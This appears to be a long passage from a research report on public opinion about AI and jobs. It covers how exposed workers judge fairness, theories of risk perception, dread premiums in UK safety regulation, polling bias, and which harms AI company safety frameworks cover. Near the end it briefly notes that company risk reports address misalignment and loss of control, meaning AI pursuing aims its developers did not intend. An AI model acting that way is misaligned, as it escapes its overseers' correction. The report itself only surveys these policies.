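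Acceptance varied with participants' gender, education and employment status, and people who knew more about the ethics of AI were less accepting. Employment status is a poor measure of occupational exposure, and each group of around 100 people would be too small to compare many occupations.

Friis and Riley (2025), in *Performance or Principle*, examined how many objections to AI would remain if it did the job better. They asked 2,357 US adults to judge ten occupations each, drawn at random from 940. Respondents said whether AI should take over the job's core tasks with its current abilities, and then whether it should if it outperformed people at those tasks and cost much less. Majorities supported automating 30% of the occupations with AI's current abilities and 58% under the imagined conditions.

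Friis and Riley also measured what they call moral repugnance, the belief that using AI in a job is wrong however well it performs. *Morally Repugnant AI* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026) describes the method. Respondents rated seven statements, such as one that the job should stay off-limits to machines no matter how advanced they become, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a score from 1 to 7. The researchers called an occupation morally repugnant to automate only if the entire 95% confidence interval for its average score was above the midpoint of 4. About 12% of the occupations met this test.

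| Highest repugnance | Score | Lowest repugnance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

The high score for judges agrees with the fear of AI judges that Dong and colleagues found in 20 countries. Each occupation had only about 25 ratings (23,570 ratings over 940 occupations), so the position of any single occupation is uncertain. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, an occupation would need an average of about 4.7 for its confidence interval to lie entirely above the midpoint of 4. The 12% therefore probably undercounts the occupations with a true average above 4.

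Most objections to AI in particular jobs thus seem to weaken as the technology improves. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* appears to contradict this. It reports that most people surveyed did not oppose AI, but most of those who did said they would not change their minds even if it proved beneficial. A summary of the research in Marginal Revolution's blog post *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that people's moral views of AI in art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions were correlated, as though each person had a single moral view of AI.

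Both results can be true because they count different things. Suppose that 45 of every 100 people support automating a job today and 55 would support it if AI outperformed humans. Friis and Riley would count the occupation as having moved to majority support, but 45 of the 55 original opponents, or 82%, would still be opposed. People can also easily tell a researcher that nothing would change their view, and that answer may not predict what they do when a better and cheaper service is available.

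Friis and Riley's results also show that the public does not necessarily want to protect the workers most exposed to AI. Data entry keyers are among the most exposed on Anthropic's measure, yet the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* lists them among the occupations that people find it morally acceptable to automate. The occupations where the public resists AI tend to pay more and to employ more white workers and more women.

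Respondents almost always judged other people's jobs. SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), an article about the study, notes that the survey did not ask whether people would accept their own occupation being automated. Each respondent rated ten random occupations, so only about 25 of the 2,357 would have rated their own job by chance. Riley expects that people may be less comfortable with automation when they have more at stake.

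Downes and colleagues interviewed academics and communications professionals, two groups whose work AI can do much of, about which of their own tasks they gave to generative AI and why. Few rejected AI for their whole job. One academic would use it to get the key points for a lecture but not to write the lecture, because it would no longer be her contribution. A marketer would let it make infographics but not pictures of products for sale, because customers need to trust those pictures. These objections were partly about honesty, which fear of losing their jobs does not explain. But the study had no comparison group from less exposed occupations, and people may prefer to give ethical reasons when researchers interview them about ethics.

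Eriksson (2025), in *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable*, offers a framework for predicting, from a few qualities of an AI application, whether it will meet moral resistance. A company could use it to anticipate objections before building a product, but it would not show whether exposed workers object to different applications than other people do.

### How to test whether exposure affects fairness judgments

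None of these studies compares the fairness judgments of people in more and less exposed occupations. Kim and colleagues varied who lost out but grouped participants by race. Nikolova recorded whether respondents worked, but did not compare occupations. Bigman's sample of Norwegian technology workers comes closest to allowing such a comparison, but it differs from the other samples in country as well as occupation.

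A study to fill this gap would recruit workers across the whole range of exposure and record their tasks, how often they use AI and how threatened they feel. A few weeks later, each person would judge the fairness of eight decisions. Some would concern work, such as a promotion or a redundancy, and others would concern matters outside work, such as a loan. The researchers would randomly vary whether AI or a person decided, whether the respondent won or lost, and whether there was a right of appeal.

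The main result would come from the equation

F = a + bA + cE + d(A × E) + error.

F is the fairness rating, A is 1 if AI made the decision and 0 if a person did, and E is 1 for workers in exposed occupations and 0 for others. The coefficient d measures how much further ratings fall among exposed workers than among other workers when AI, rather than a person, makes the decision. Suppose exposed workers rate human decisions 4.5 and AI decisions 3.6, while other workers rate them 4.2 and 3.8. Then d is (3.6 − 4.5) − (3.8 − 4.2), or −0.5. Comparing only the ratings of AI decisions would give −0.2, because exposed workers in this example also rate human decisions 0.3 higher than other workers do.

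If personal stakes drive fairness judgments, d should be clearly negative for decisions about work and close to zero for loans. If dread drives them, removing the right of appeal should lower fairness ratings by about the same amount in every occupation. If familiarity drives them, ratings should differ between users and non-users of AI within the same job.

Such a study would need many participants, or many judgments from each. If each person judged only one decision, the standard error of d would be about 4/√N standard deviations for N people. An 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.1, similar in size to the effects Nikolova found on job quality, would then require (2.8 × 4/0.1)², or about 12,500 people. If each person instead judged four AI decisions and four human ones, differences in how generously people rate would cancel out. If those differences make up half of the total variation, the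 standard error falls to about 1/√N and about 800 people would be enough. The number needed would be higher in practice, because people also differ in how much they mind AI.

Exposed workers would still differ from others in education and temperament, so a negative d would not prove that exposure caused it. The researchers could address this by telling a random half of the workers how automatable their occupation is, as Lergetporer and his colleagues did in Germany. That information raised worries about work by only 0.097 standard deviations. Even if fairness ratings changed by as much, the researchers would need about 3,300 people, each judging one decision, to detect the change reliably.

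## Arguments over how much weight public concern should carry

Even if researchers established why some workers judge AI more harshly than others, regulators would still have to decide how much weight to give those judgments. Psychologists and legal scholars had much the same argument about nuclear power, pesticides and handguns long before ChatGPT. They disagreed mainly about whether public fear reflects mistakes or values. AI adds a difficulty, because many people with opinions about it stand to gain or lose from it.

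### Values that a count of deaths omits

Slovic found that experts' judgments of risk closely followed the number of people a hazard kills each year. Laypeople could estimate those deaths fairly well when asked, but their judgments of risk also reflected consent, control and the potential for catastrophe. In *Perception of Risk*, he accepted that the public often lacks information, but argued that these concerns are legitimate and that expert estimates usually omit them.

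Suppose two companies each use AI to replace 50 of their 1,000 staff. One agrees the plan with its employees and shares the savings with those who leave. The other tells its employees by email and gives the savings to its owners. On Slovic's view, the second company's staff have good reason to say they were treated worse, and an expert who counts only lost jobs misses this.

The argument shows that consent and fairness matter, but not how much. It also doesn't cover every judgment that mentions them, because some of those judgments are partly factual. A frightened person can be wrong, for example, about whether humans can control an AI system. The German public thought loss of control was much more likely than AI researchers did, so a regulator who took the public's concern at face value would adopt its forecast along with its values.

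### Strong emotion and neglected odds

Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that when a possible outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and give too little weight to how likely it is. When researchers vividly described the cancer that arsenic in drinking water can cause, people offered to pay about the same amount to remove a risk as to remove one ten times larger. Governments that respond to such fears can make the same mistake. After residents of Love Canal, a New York neighbourhood beside an old chemical dump, blamed the waste for their illnesses, the US government began aggressively cleaning up such sites without examining how likely they were to cause illness.

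Sunstein, a legal scholar, wants agencies to rely on cost-benefit analysis, estimating how likely and how large a harm is and comparing the benefit of reducing it with the cost. He also wants a central office to check their work. He has less faith in informing the public. At Love Canal, officials publicised studies that found little evidence of harm, but residents became no calmer. He therefore argues that any disclosure of a tiny risk should put it in context, and that the best way to reduce an unjustified fear may be to change the subject.

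The German respondents rated AI judges as both unlikely and very risky. This looks like probability neglect, unless they took "how risky" to mean "how bad if it happened", in which case they weren't ignoring probability.

Sunstein concedes that ordinary people sometimes care, rationally, about values that experts disregard. He also concedes that when nobody can assign probabilities, it is reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Catastrophe from AI may be such a case, since experts disagree so widely about how likely it is, whereas economists can estimate job loss from payroll records and job advertisements. By his own reasoning, the case for planning around the worst outcome is therefore strongest for harms on which an exposed worker has no special stake or knowledge.

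Fear also does harm, whether or not it is justified. In *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003), Sunstein argues that governments should reduce even unjustified fear if the benefits of doing so exceed the costs. If a bookkeeper sleeps badly or abandons a training course because she wrongly expects AI to replace her, she suffers a real harm. Regulators can include that harm in a cost-benefit analysis without accepting her forecast.

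### Disputes over risk as disputes over values

In *Fear of Democracy*, a review of Sunstein's book *Laws of Fear*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) objected that he had left out culture. They argued that people tend to see things as dangerous when those things conflict with their idea of a good society. On guns, for example, someone who prizes self-reliance worries about being unable to defend her family, while someone who dislikes what private guns stand for worries about shootings. If such fears express values, handing the decision to experts with a cost-benefit analysis removes from the law both citizens' errors and their views on how people should live.

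Kahan, in *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation*, accepts that scientists know more than the public about the size of risks, but denies that they have any special insight into the values that laws should express. Some people object to nuclear power partly because it leaves toxic waste for later generations to deal with. An estimate of the chance that those generations will find a solution does not answer that objection. Similarly, someone who thinks it is wrong for a machine to sentence a defendant may not be swayed by evidence that the machine makes fewer mistakes.

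If emotion is only a shortcut for people who lack information, as Sunstein's account implies, it should matter less as people learn more. Kahan and his colleagues tested this with nanotechnology. About 80% of their participants had heard little or nothing about it, though nearly 90% had an opinion on whether its risks would outweigh its benefits. Feelings shaped opinions more among participants who already knew something about it than among those who did not, and more among those given information before being asked for their views than among those given none. Kahan rightly calls the study inconclusive. If the information described dangers vividly, it could have strengthened people's feelings without showing that those feelings were sound.

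Sunstein replied that a democratic government must respect people's values but may ignore their errors of fact, and that culture often causes such errors. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered that a commitment to democracy rules out dismissing popular perceptions as failures of reasoning.

It is hard to separate values from factual errors in a survey. One compromise is to follow the preferences people would have if they had the facts right. Pew's survey allows a rough estimate of these. If the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs had been as low among the US public as among AI experts, about 34% of the public would have been highly concerned about job loss, rather than 56%. But this estimate treats the experts' 2024 forecasts as facts.

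Kahan later stopped assuming that society benefits when people form beliefs to match those of their group. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Is cultural cognition an instance of “bounded rationality”?* reviews ten years of research in which the people most disposed to careful reasoning were also the most divided over climate change, fracking and concealed handguns. Kahan takes this as evidence that such disputes do not come from lazy thinking. One person's belief about the climate has no effect on the climate, whereas she may lose her friends' support if she disagrees with them about it. She therefore has good reason to believe what they believe, but if everyone does so, society may fail to agree on real dangers.

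That explanation applies more to some of an exposed worker's beliefs than to others. A copywriter who wrongly believes that AI cannot do her work may turn down training she needs, but being wrong about AI's effect on elections does her almost no personal harm. Loyalty to a group should therefore distort her view of her own job less than her view of AI in general. Sunstein mentions a study with a similar lesson, in which frequent flyers would accept less expense and delay than other people to reduce the risk of an air disaster, presumably because they notice the expense and delay each time they fly.

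Stakes do not guarantee accuracy, however. In Lergetporer's experiment, two-thirds of German workers had underestimated how much of their own occupation machines could do.

### Exposed workers as witnesses and as claimants

An exposed worker's judgment might deserve more weight because she knows the tasks and will bear the loss, or less because she is an interested party. Courts deal with a similar problem by separating a plaintiff's roles as witness and claimant. The judge allows for her interest in the outcome when weighing her evidence, but that interest is also why the court hears her claim.

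A worker who judges an AI tool can be both a witness and a claimant. When a radiographer says that the tool misses certain fractures, she is a witness, and a hospital can check her claim against its records. Her interest in keeping her job is a reason to check the claim rather than ignore it. When she says that replacing her would end a career she trained ten years for, she is a claimant. Her interest is no reason to discount this complaint, since only someone with an interest could have it.

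The two reasons for giving exposed workers' views extra weight, their stake in the outcome and their knowledge of AI, favour different people. Customer service representatives have a strong claim because they may lose their jobs, but most of them do not use generative AI at work and so are poorly placed to judge what it can do, though they know better than any executive what a difficult customer needs. Giving all exposed workers the same extra weight would credit some of them with knowledge they lack.

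If regulators discounted everyone with a stake in AI, they would be left mostly with people who had thought little about it. AI companies profit from sales, and their investors from growth. People who are happy with a chatbot could lose it if the rules become too strict. Most of the AI experts Pew surveyed expected to benefit personally from AI. Much of the survey evidence on AI and jobs also comes from interested parties, since Anthropic ran some of the largest studies and Google DeepMind supported Jacobs's study. A regulator who discounted workers' views but trusted these groups would be taking a side.

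Judges and historians tend to trust statements that go against the speaker's interest, but this principle is hard to apply to AI companies, because a company that warns about its own product may be admitting something awkward or advertising how powerful the product is. Anthropic's finding that its most exposed users worry most about their jobs could be read either way.

People with a stake in AI's success can neglect probability too. Sunstein points out that state lotteries advertise with images of easy wealth, and that people buy tickets with little regard for the odds. An investor who imagines AI curing every disease may be making the same mistake as a worker who imagines permanent unemployment. Sunstein also expects interest groups to exploit emotion when they have something at stake, so regulators should check how likely the promised benefits are as carefully as they check the feared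 harms.

The principle that people affected by a decision should have a say in it supports workers' claims, but it supports other people's too. Suppose a firm replaces 100 staff with AI. Each loses £20,000, and a million customers save £3 each. If each person had one vote, the customers would outvote the workers by 10,000 to one. If votes were weighted by how much money each person gained or lost, the customers would still win, by £3 million to £2 million. The workers would win only if a pound mattered more than 1.5 times as much to someone who had just lost her income as to someone saving £3. That is plausible, but it is a judgment about fairness that does not follow from the principle.

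The principle also covers people whom a survey of exposed workers would miss, such as graduates who cannot find a first job. Who is affected depends on the policy option. Allowing an AI system to replace translators mainly affects translators, while banning it also affects migrants who cannot afford a human translator.

The principle is therefore better at ensuring that people with a lot to lose are heard than at ranking opinions. It supports giving exposed workers a strong voice on replacement, monitoring and fairness at work, but no more say than anyone else on election misinformation or loss of human control, where they have no special knowledge and no more to lose than others.

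### What British safety regulators pay to prevent dreaded deaths

The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, has tried to quantify dread. It weighs the cost of safety measures using a "value of preventing a fatality". The philosopher Jonathan Wolff quotes HSE's explanation that this is a sum of what people will pay for small reductions in risk, not the price of a life. If the value is £1 million, cutting a person's risk of death by one in 100,000 is worth £10 to her. Wolff asks whether it is morally defensible to use different values for different kinds of death.

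HSE's 2001 policy document, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, took the value of about £1 million that the government used for preventing a road death and doubled it for cancer. A draft HSE checklist from July 2004, in the files of the pipeline operators' association UKOPA (2004), set the basic value at £1.25 million and doubled it to £2.5 million for cancer. In 2007 prices, the basic value was about £1.5 million, which implies £3 million for cancer.

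HSE doubled the value it put on preventing a cancer death because cancer usually brings a long illness and the dread of approaching death. An early British survey had also found that people would pay almost twice as much to prevent cancer deaths as to prevent the same number of road deaths. HSE thought people would pay a premium only to prevent cancer deaths, so it added nothing for rail crashes or explosions, although Slovic's work suggests that people dread disasters that kill many at once.

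In 2001 HSE also promised research on whether the premium was justified. HSE's *Valuation of health and safety benefits* describes three studies that followed. Researchers at the University of Newcastle looked mainly at causes of almost instant death, such as road and rail accidents, and at what people wanted for their own safety. A team from East Anglia, Durham and Queen Mary, London, included deaths that follow long periods of pain, such as deaths from lung or breast cancer. HSE later funded a third study, *Latency, Dread and Cancer Risks*, to separate the effects of dread, illness before death, and latency, which is the delay between exposure and the onset of cancer.

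Latency lowers the value of preventing a cancer death because HSE discounts future health benefits at an effective rate of 1.5% a year. If the doubled value for cancer deaths makes no allowance for delay, preventing a cancer death 20 years from now is worth about 1.5 times as much as preventing a road death today (2/1.015²⁰). At the Treasury's ordinary rate of 3.5%, the premium would vanish after about 20 years. If survey respondents already allowed for the delay, discounting would count it twice.

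Probability neglect is a bigger problem for the evidence. If people offer £20 to remove a cancer risk whatever its size, they appear to value preventing a death at £2 million when the survey describes a risk of one in 100,000, and at £20 million when it describes a risk of one in a million. A premium based on such answers may partly reflect the size of the risk that the researchers happened to choose. Cost-benefit analysis that uses this premium to value preventing a death would then contain the error that Sunstein wanted it to remove.

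The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* recommends wider use of evidence-based values to make decisions more consistent, and calls for more studies of how those values should vary with context. A later UK government review still found only limited evidence on how context affects the value of a year of life, which can be used instead of a value per death. The choice between the two matters for cancer. If a typical road victim loses 40 years of life and a typical cancer victim loses 15, the doubled value per death for cancer makes each year lost to cancer worth more than five times as much as each year lost on the road.

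Current guidance does not settle the question. HSE's main page on cost-benefit analysis, updated in April 2023, gives no multiplier for cancer. It refers readers to *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, where the doubling appears, and to a separate checklist for inspectors.

The page does contain multipliers for how far the cost of a safety measure may exceed its benefit. British law requires an employer to take a practicable safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE's nuclear inspectors started from the position that a cost of up to three times the benefit is not grossly disproportionate for risks to workers. For the public, the factor was two for low risks and ten for high ones. HSE therefore gave more weight to how much danger a person is in than to how frightening the death would be. Moving from low to high risk multiplied what a nuclear operator might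 have to spend by five, while the dread of cancer multiplied it by two.

The lower factor for workers may reflect the idea that they accepted the job's risks and are paid for them, which would apply Slovic's point about consent. This is a poor argument against exposed workers today, because a translator who took up the profession in 2010 never agreed to compete with AI.

HSE's doubling shows that a regulator can include a value other than the number of deaths in a cost-benefit analysis, as long as it states the size of the adjustment. A limited premium seldom changes priorities. If a regulator estimated the harm from AI fraud at 100 and from AI judges at 30, doubling the second for dread would still leave fraud first. Doubling would change the order only when the two estimates were within a factor of two of each other, and estimates of AI harms are often less precise than that. The basic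 value of preventing a death is also uncertain by more than the premium. In 2019 British agencies used about £1.8 million, while the US Department of Transportation used $9.6 million, over four times as much.

### Concern from exposure and concern from pessimism

Some of these arguments depend on why people are worried. If concern about AI rises with real exposure, exposed workers' opinions are evidence about where harm is likely, but if it reflects general pessimism, those opinions are better evidence about the respondents than about AI.

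| Argument | If concern follows real exposure | If concern follows general pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed workers know the tasks | Holds for harms at work | Fails, since their worry does not come from that knowledge |
| Exposed workers bear the loss | Holds, and worry helps to show who they are | Holds, but worry is a poor guide to who they are |
| Workers are interested parties | A reason to check their factual claims | Mostly fails, since the worry does not come from their interest |
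| Consent, control and fairness matter (Slovic) | Holds | Holds |
| People neglect probability (Sunstein) | Weaker for job loss, stronger elsewhere | Stronger |
| Disputes over risk are disputes over values (Kahan) | Weaker, since data can settle much of the dispute | Holds only if the pessimism expresses values |
| Fear is itself a cost | Holds | Holds |

Slovic's argument holds whether people worry about AI because their jobs are threatened or because they are generally pessimistic, since it concerns the hazard and not the person who worries about it. Surveillance without consent is objectionable whoever objects to it. Kahan's argument depends on what kind of pessimism people have. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that egalitarian values helped to explain Americans' views of AI, and concern based on such values is the kind Kahan wants regulators to respect. But Rafe and colleagues found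 that Americans who were more alarmed about AI also thought local driving hazards more serious. Someone who finds most things dangerous is not expressing a view of the good society, so a regulator has little reason to treat that person's worry about AI as a reason to act on AI in particular.

The evidence suggests that fear of job loss is moderately greater in exposed occupations, while views on AI's wider effects and on regulation depend much more on people's general attitude to AI than on occupational exposure. The case for giving exposed workers' concerns extra weight is therefore strongest when they judge how AI will affect their own kind of work. This is a reason to take their evidence and losses seriously, but their forecasts may still be wrong.

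## How regulators and AI companies can use opinion when setting priorities

A regulator who asks people about AI can learn facts about their work, what they value and what they are likely to resist. Polls are much weaker evidence of how probable a harm is, especially a rare one, so a ranking of public worries does not reliably show which risks are greatest.

### What opinion is evidence of

Workers know things that exposure scores leave out. In the Spanish survey by Gallego and colleagues, workers' reports of their own tasks predicted their concern about technology, while a standard score for their occupation did not. The scores can also leave out whole technologies. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota who fears for his job because he expects self-driving trucks to run day and night. He may be wrong about the timing,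 but scores designed for language models don't cover self-driving trucks. They rate physical work such as driving low, so a regulator who relied on them would class his job as barely exposed.

Employers and workers also know different things about the same workplaces. For King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), Opinium surveyed 2,000 members of the UK public in April 2026, including 1,215 workers, and 506 senior decision-makers in businesses with more than ten staff. Among decision-makers whose businesses used AI, 86% said it had improved productivity, but only 33% of workers who used AI said it made them better at their jobs. Both groups could be right, since a company can save money on a task that its staff do no better than before.

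Most employers (88%) were also confident that they knew how their staff used AI. Yet 42% of workers said their employer had given them no clear guidance on using it, and among those who used AI, a quarter rarely or never checked its output. Regulators should therefore ask workers about errors, but ask employers about hiring, because people with jobs cannot report vacancies that never appeared. Of the businesses using AI, 22% had cut roles or reduced hiring because of it.

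Polls are also the obvious way to learn what people value, since experts have no special knowledge of that. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten US adults would let AI alone decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. For each decision, 45% to 54% wanted no AI involved. This fits the fear of AI judges that Dong and colleagues found in 20 countries. Friis and Riley found that many objections weaken when people imagine AI outperforming humans, so regulators should ask whether better performance would change people's minds before treating an objection as permanent.

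Finally, opinion helps to predict resistance and loss of trust, even when people's fears are inaccurate. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports that majorities across age groups and education levels share this doubt. People who feel this way may not bother to report a faulty system. In the experiments by Granulo and colleagues, participants who considered a future in which AI replaced workers were also less willing to engage politically with AI. But Battiston and colleagues no longer found effects on policy views two months after their experiment, so one alarming poll is weak evidence of lasting resistance.

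### Why polls are weak evidence of probability

People are best at estimating risks they encounter often. US workers, for instance, predict ordinary job loss fairly well. Nobody has similar experience of losing control of an AI system, or of a biological attack planned with a chatbot, so people have had no chance to correct their guesses. The German public thought loss of control was much more likely than AI researchers did, and its risk ratings barely reflected how likely it thought each development was.

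Probability matters most for the rarest harms. A hypothetical accident that would kill a million people has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year if its annual chance is one in 1,000, but only ten if the chance is one in 100,000. Almost everyone would dread such an accident at either probability, so a poll about worry would not help a regulator choose between the two estimates.

Experts also disagree widely about such probabilities, as the Delphi study and the ratings by German academics showed. But they can test models, study near-misses and publish their reasoning for others to criticise, whereas survey answers usually come without any reasoning.

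### How the mix of respondents can change the top priority

Even as a measure of what people care about, a poll can mislead if it includes too many exposed workers. In an invented example, 30% of a country's workers have exposed jobs, and a regulator asks workers which AI harms should be top priorities, letting them name several. Among exposed workers, 60% choose job loss, compared with 40% of the rest, while 49% of each group choose fraud. The national figure for job loss is 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 40, or 46%, so fraud comes first. But if exposed workers made up more than 45% of the poll's sample and the results were not weighted, job loss would come first.

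Suppose the regulator instead uses an online panel in which 60% of members have exposed jobs, perhaps because office workers are more likely to join. The figure for job loss becomes 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40, or 52%, and job loss ranks first although nobody's opinion has changed. Job loss overtakes fraud whenever exposed workers make up more than 45% of the panel.

| Whose answers the regulator counts | Exposed share | Job loss | Fraud |
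|---|---|---|---|
| The whole workforce | 30% | 46% | 49% |
| The online panel, unweighted | 60% | 52% | 49% |
| The online panel, weighted to match the workforce | 30% | 46% | 49% |
| The whole workforce, with each exposed worker counted twice | 46% | 49.2% | 49% |

Weighting solves the problem if the pollster knows who is exposed. Each exposed panel member counts as half a person (0.3/0.6), each of the others counts as 1.75 people (0.7/0.4), and the figure for job loss returns to 46%. In practice, pollsters tend to weight by other characteristics. The polling centre AP-NORC weighted its July 2026 results by age, gender, region, race, education and past vote (*July 2026 Methodology*, 2026). King's College London's weights for the UK public included whether people worked, but not their occupation. Weighting by education would help a little, because exposed workers have more schooling on average,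 but a panel could have the right share of graduates and still include too many analysts and too few nurses.

Weighting also makes a poll less precise. With these weights, a panel of 1,000 is only as precise as a random sample of about 730. If people's answers about the two harms were unrelated, the standard error of the gap between job loss and fraud would be about 2.6 points. Fraud's three-point lead could easily be due to chance, so the regulator should treat the two as tied.

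Weighting cannot determine who counts as exposed. Claude and Gemini models rate accountants' exposure quite differently, so whether accountants count as exposed could depend on which model is used. Weighting also assumes that exposed workers who join panels think like those who don't.

Unlike the other rows of the table, the last row deliberately gives exposed workers extra influence. There is a case for this when the question concerns their own kind of work. But counting them twice puts job loss level with fraud or just ahead, so a regulator who does this should also publish the ordinary result. Reporting the two groups separately is more informative, because it shows that exposed workers put job loss ahead by 60% to 49%, while other workers put fraud ahead by 49% to 40%. An overall figure of 46% or 52% hides this disagreement.

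### Repeating and rewording the question

Asking the same question repeatedly shows whether opinion is changing. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70% of US adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities in March 2026, up from 56% in April 2025. Because the wording stayed the same, the 14-point rise is much better evidence of a change than a comparison between two pollsters would be. The rise does not show whether people were responding to layoffs, better AI or news coverage, or whether their forecast had become more accurate.

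Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports answers to the same core questions from about 1,300 US adults in February and March 2026 and a similar number in June and July, broken down by how much people used AI. This breakdown is more useful than a single total, but the groups change as more people start using AI. Rutgers researchers found that the share of US adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in their latest survey.

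When some non-users start using AI, the share of non-users who are worried can change even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 50 of every 100 people had never used AI, and 22 of them then started. If half of those 22 were worried and 80% of the remaining 28 were, the share of non-users who were worried would rise from 67% to 80%. Surveys that follow the same people over time avoid this problem.

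A poll's answer options matter as much as its sample. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), AP-NORC reports a poll of 2,140 US adults from late September 2026. About eight in ten thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many thought the same about protecting workers. People could give both goals the top rating, so the poll cannot show which they would put first.

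Making respondents choose between AI harms produces a ranking, but that ranking can depend on the options offered. Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that voters who had to choose leaned towards worrying more about economic disruption than about AI escaping human control. In a Politico poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 29% were most concerned about higher electricity costs, 24% about blackouts and 21% about job loss. Without the two electricity options, job loss might have ranked first. Regulators should therefore check which harms respondents could choose from before using a ranking.

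### What people ask for and what politicians propose

In the King's College London survey, 69% of the public worried about the economic effects of AI job losses, and 38% of workers worried that AI would replace their own job. Graduates were more likely than other workers to worry about their own jobs (45% against 34%), as one would expect if worry follows exposure. The survey also made people choose between competing goals, which makes it more useful for setting priorities than a list of worries.

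| Preferred option | Public | Workers | Employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate AI companies closely, even if this slows development | 66% | 65% | 66% |
| Protect jobs and conditions, even if growth is weaker | 53% | 52% | 48% |
| Encourage businesses to adopt AI, even if some jobs go | 22% | 25% | 47% |
| Guarantee retraining for displaced workers | 53% | 53% | 51% |
| Tax companies that replace workers, to fund retraining | 53% | 53% | 49% |
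| Let companies adopt AI without extra taxes | 21% | 24% | 43% |

Employers differ most from workers on questions where protection would cost businesses money. Personal stakes are a likely reason. The two groups agree on close regulation of AI companies, which few of these employers run.

American opinion on the pace of AI is similar. Labow reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose "too fast", but 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well.

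Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, examined what politicians propose. They collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, and used keywords in many languages to find those that might concern AI. A Gemini model then picked out 5,317 speeches that linked AI to work and labelled the responses they proposed. On a test set of 538 speeches, the model and a person agreed on whether a speech was relevant in 97.8% of cases.

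Of the responses that speakers mentioned in speeches on AI and work, 55.2% were about enabling AI through investment and support for adoption, 21.8% about regulating or restricting it, 20.6% about training, and 2.3% (125 mentions) about compensation such as unemployment benefits or a basic income. These speeches made up only about 0.6% of all speeches in early 2026.

The low figure for compensation is poor evidence that parliaments ignore what workers want. Chueri and Törnberg counted retraining as training and robot taxes as regulation, so the two retraining policies that 53% of the British public supported would mostly fall outside compensation. In the Spanish experiment by Gallego and colleagues, thinking about technology increased support for slowing it down but not for benefits. Politicians may talk little about compensation partly because voters do not ask for it.

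There may be a bigger mismatch over regulation, though Chueri and Törnberg say they cannot establish a gap between the public and its representatives. Two-thirds of the British public wanted close regulation even if it slowed development, while parliamentary speakers mentioned enabling AI about two and a half times as often as restricting it. But the British question covered AI companies in general, and the speeches concerned work in many countries. A government can also both pay for AI training centres and regulate AI.

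The breakdown of the regulation proposals is more useful to a labour regulator. The largest group, at 36.1%, concerned copyright, the creative industries and the media. Safeguards against displacement made up 27.2%, and the smallest group, covering platform work, human oversight and management by algorithm, made up 13.0%. That smallest group is only about 3% of all proposed responses, including those that weren't about regulation, although workers probably know more about being managed by software than politicians do. The groups come from an exploratory analysis, so the exact shares are uncertain.

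Regulators could also miss many of exposed workers' concerns if they rely on elected representatives to report them. Earlier research linked exposure to automation with support for the radical right, yet radical-right speakers mostly presented AI as an opportunity, much as other right-wing parties did. About nine in ten radical-left speeches with a clear view presented it as a threat to work.

### Which harms company safety frameworks cover

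AI companies set their own priorities in safety frameworks that focus on catastrophes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and EU rules, covers cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and weapons such as biological and nuclear ones. Its definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Its categories do not include job loss or discrimination.

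The words "single incident" are part of the reason. If 10,000 people each lost a job paying $100,000 a year, they would lose $1 billion in annual pay, but hundreds of separate employers might have made the cuts. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes further tests in OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Job loss would probably fail these tests because it is an old problem that often builds up slowly, and discrimination is not new either.

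Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks (page last updated on 2 December 2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers subjects including misalignment (AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend), the automation of AI research, and new biological and chemical weapons.

Anthropic deals with more ordinary harms through its rules for customers. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced new wording on fake accounts, elections, and high-risk uses in areas such as health and finance. These rules come closer to addressing the public's worries about fraud and false information. But a usage policy can only restrict what customers do with a model, and it would not stop an employer from lawfully replacing its staff.

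Companies show little sign of using opinion surveys to choose which risks their frameworks cover. OpenAI lists academics, independent experts, industry bodies, governments and "other stakeholders" as sources of advice, but does not mention surveys of workers or the public. Anthropic has run some of the largest surveys on AI, and in one of them Americans worried about job loss more than any other harm. Yet it says it bases the yearly changes to its usage policy on what its models can do and on customer feedback. That feedback would miss exposed workers who avoid Claude. It is unclear whether the surveys influence Anthropic's choice of catastrophic risks in some less public way.

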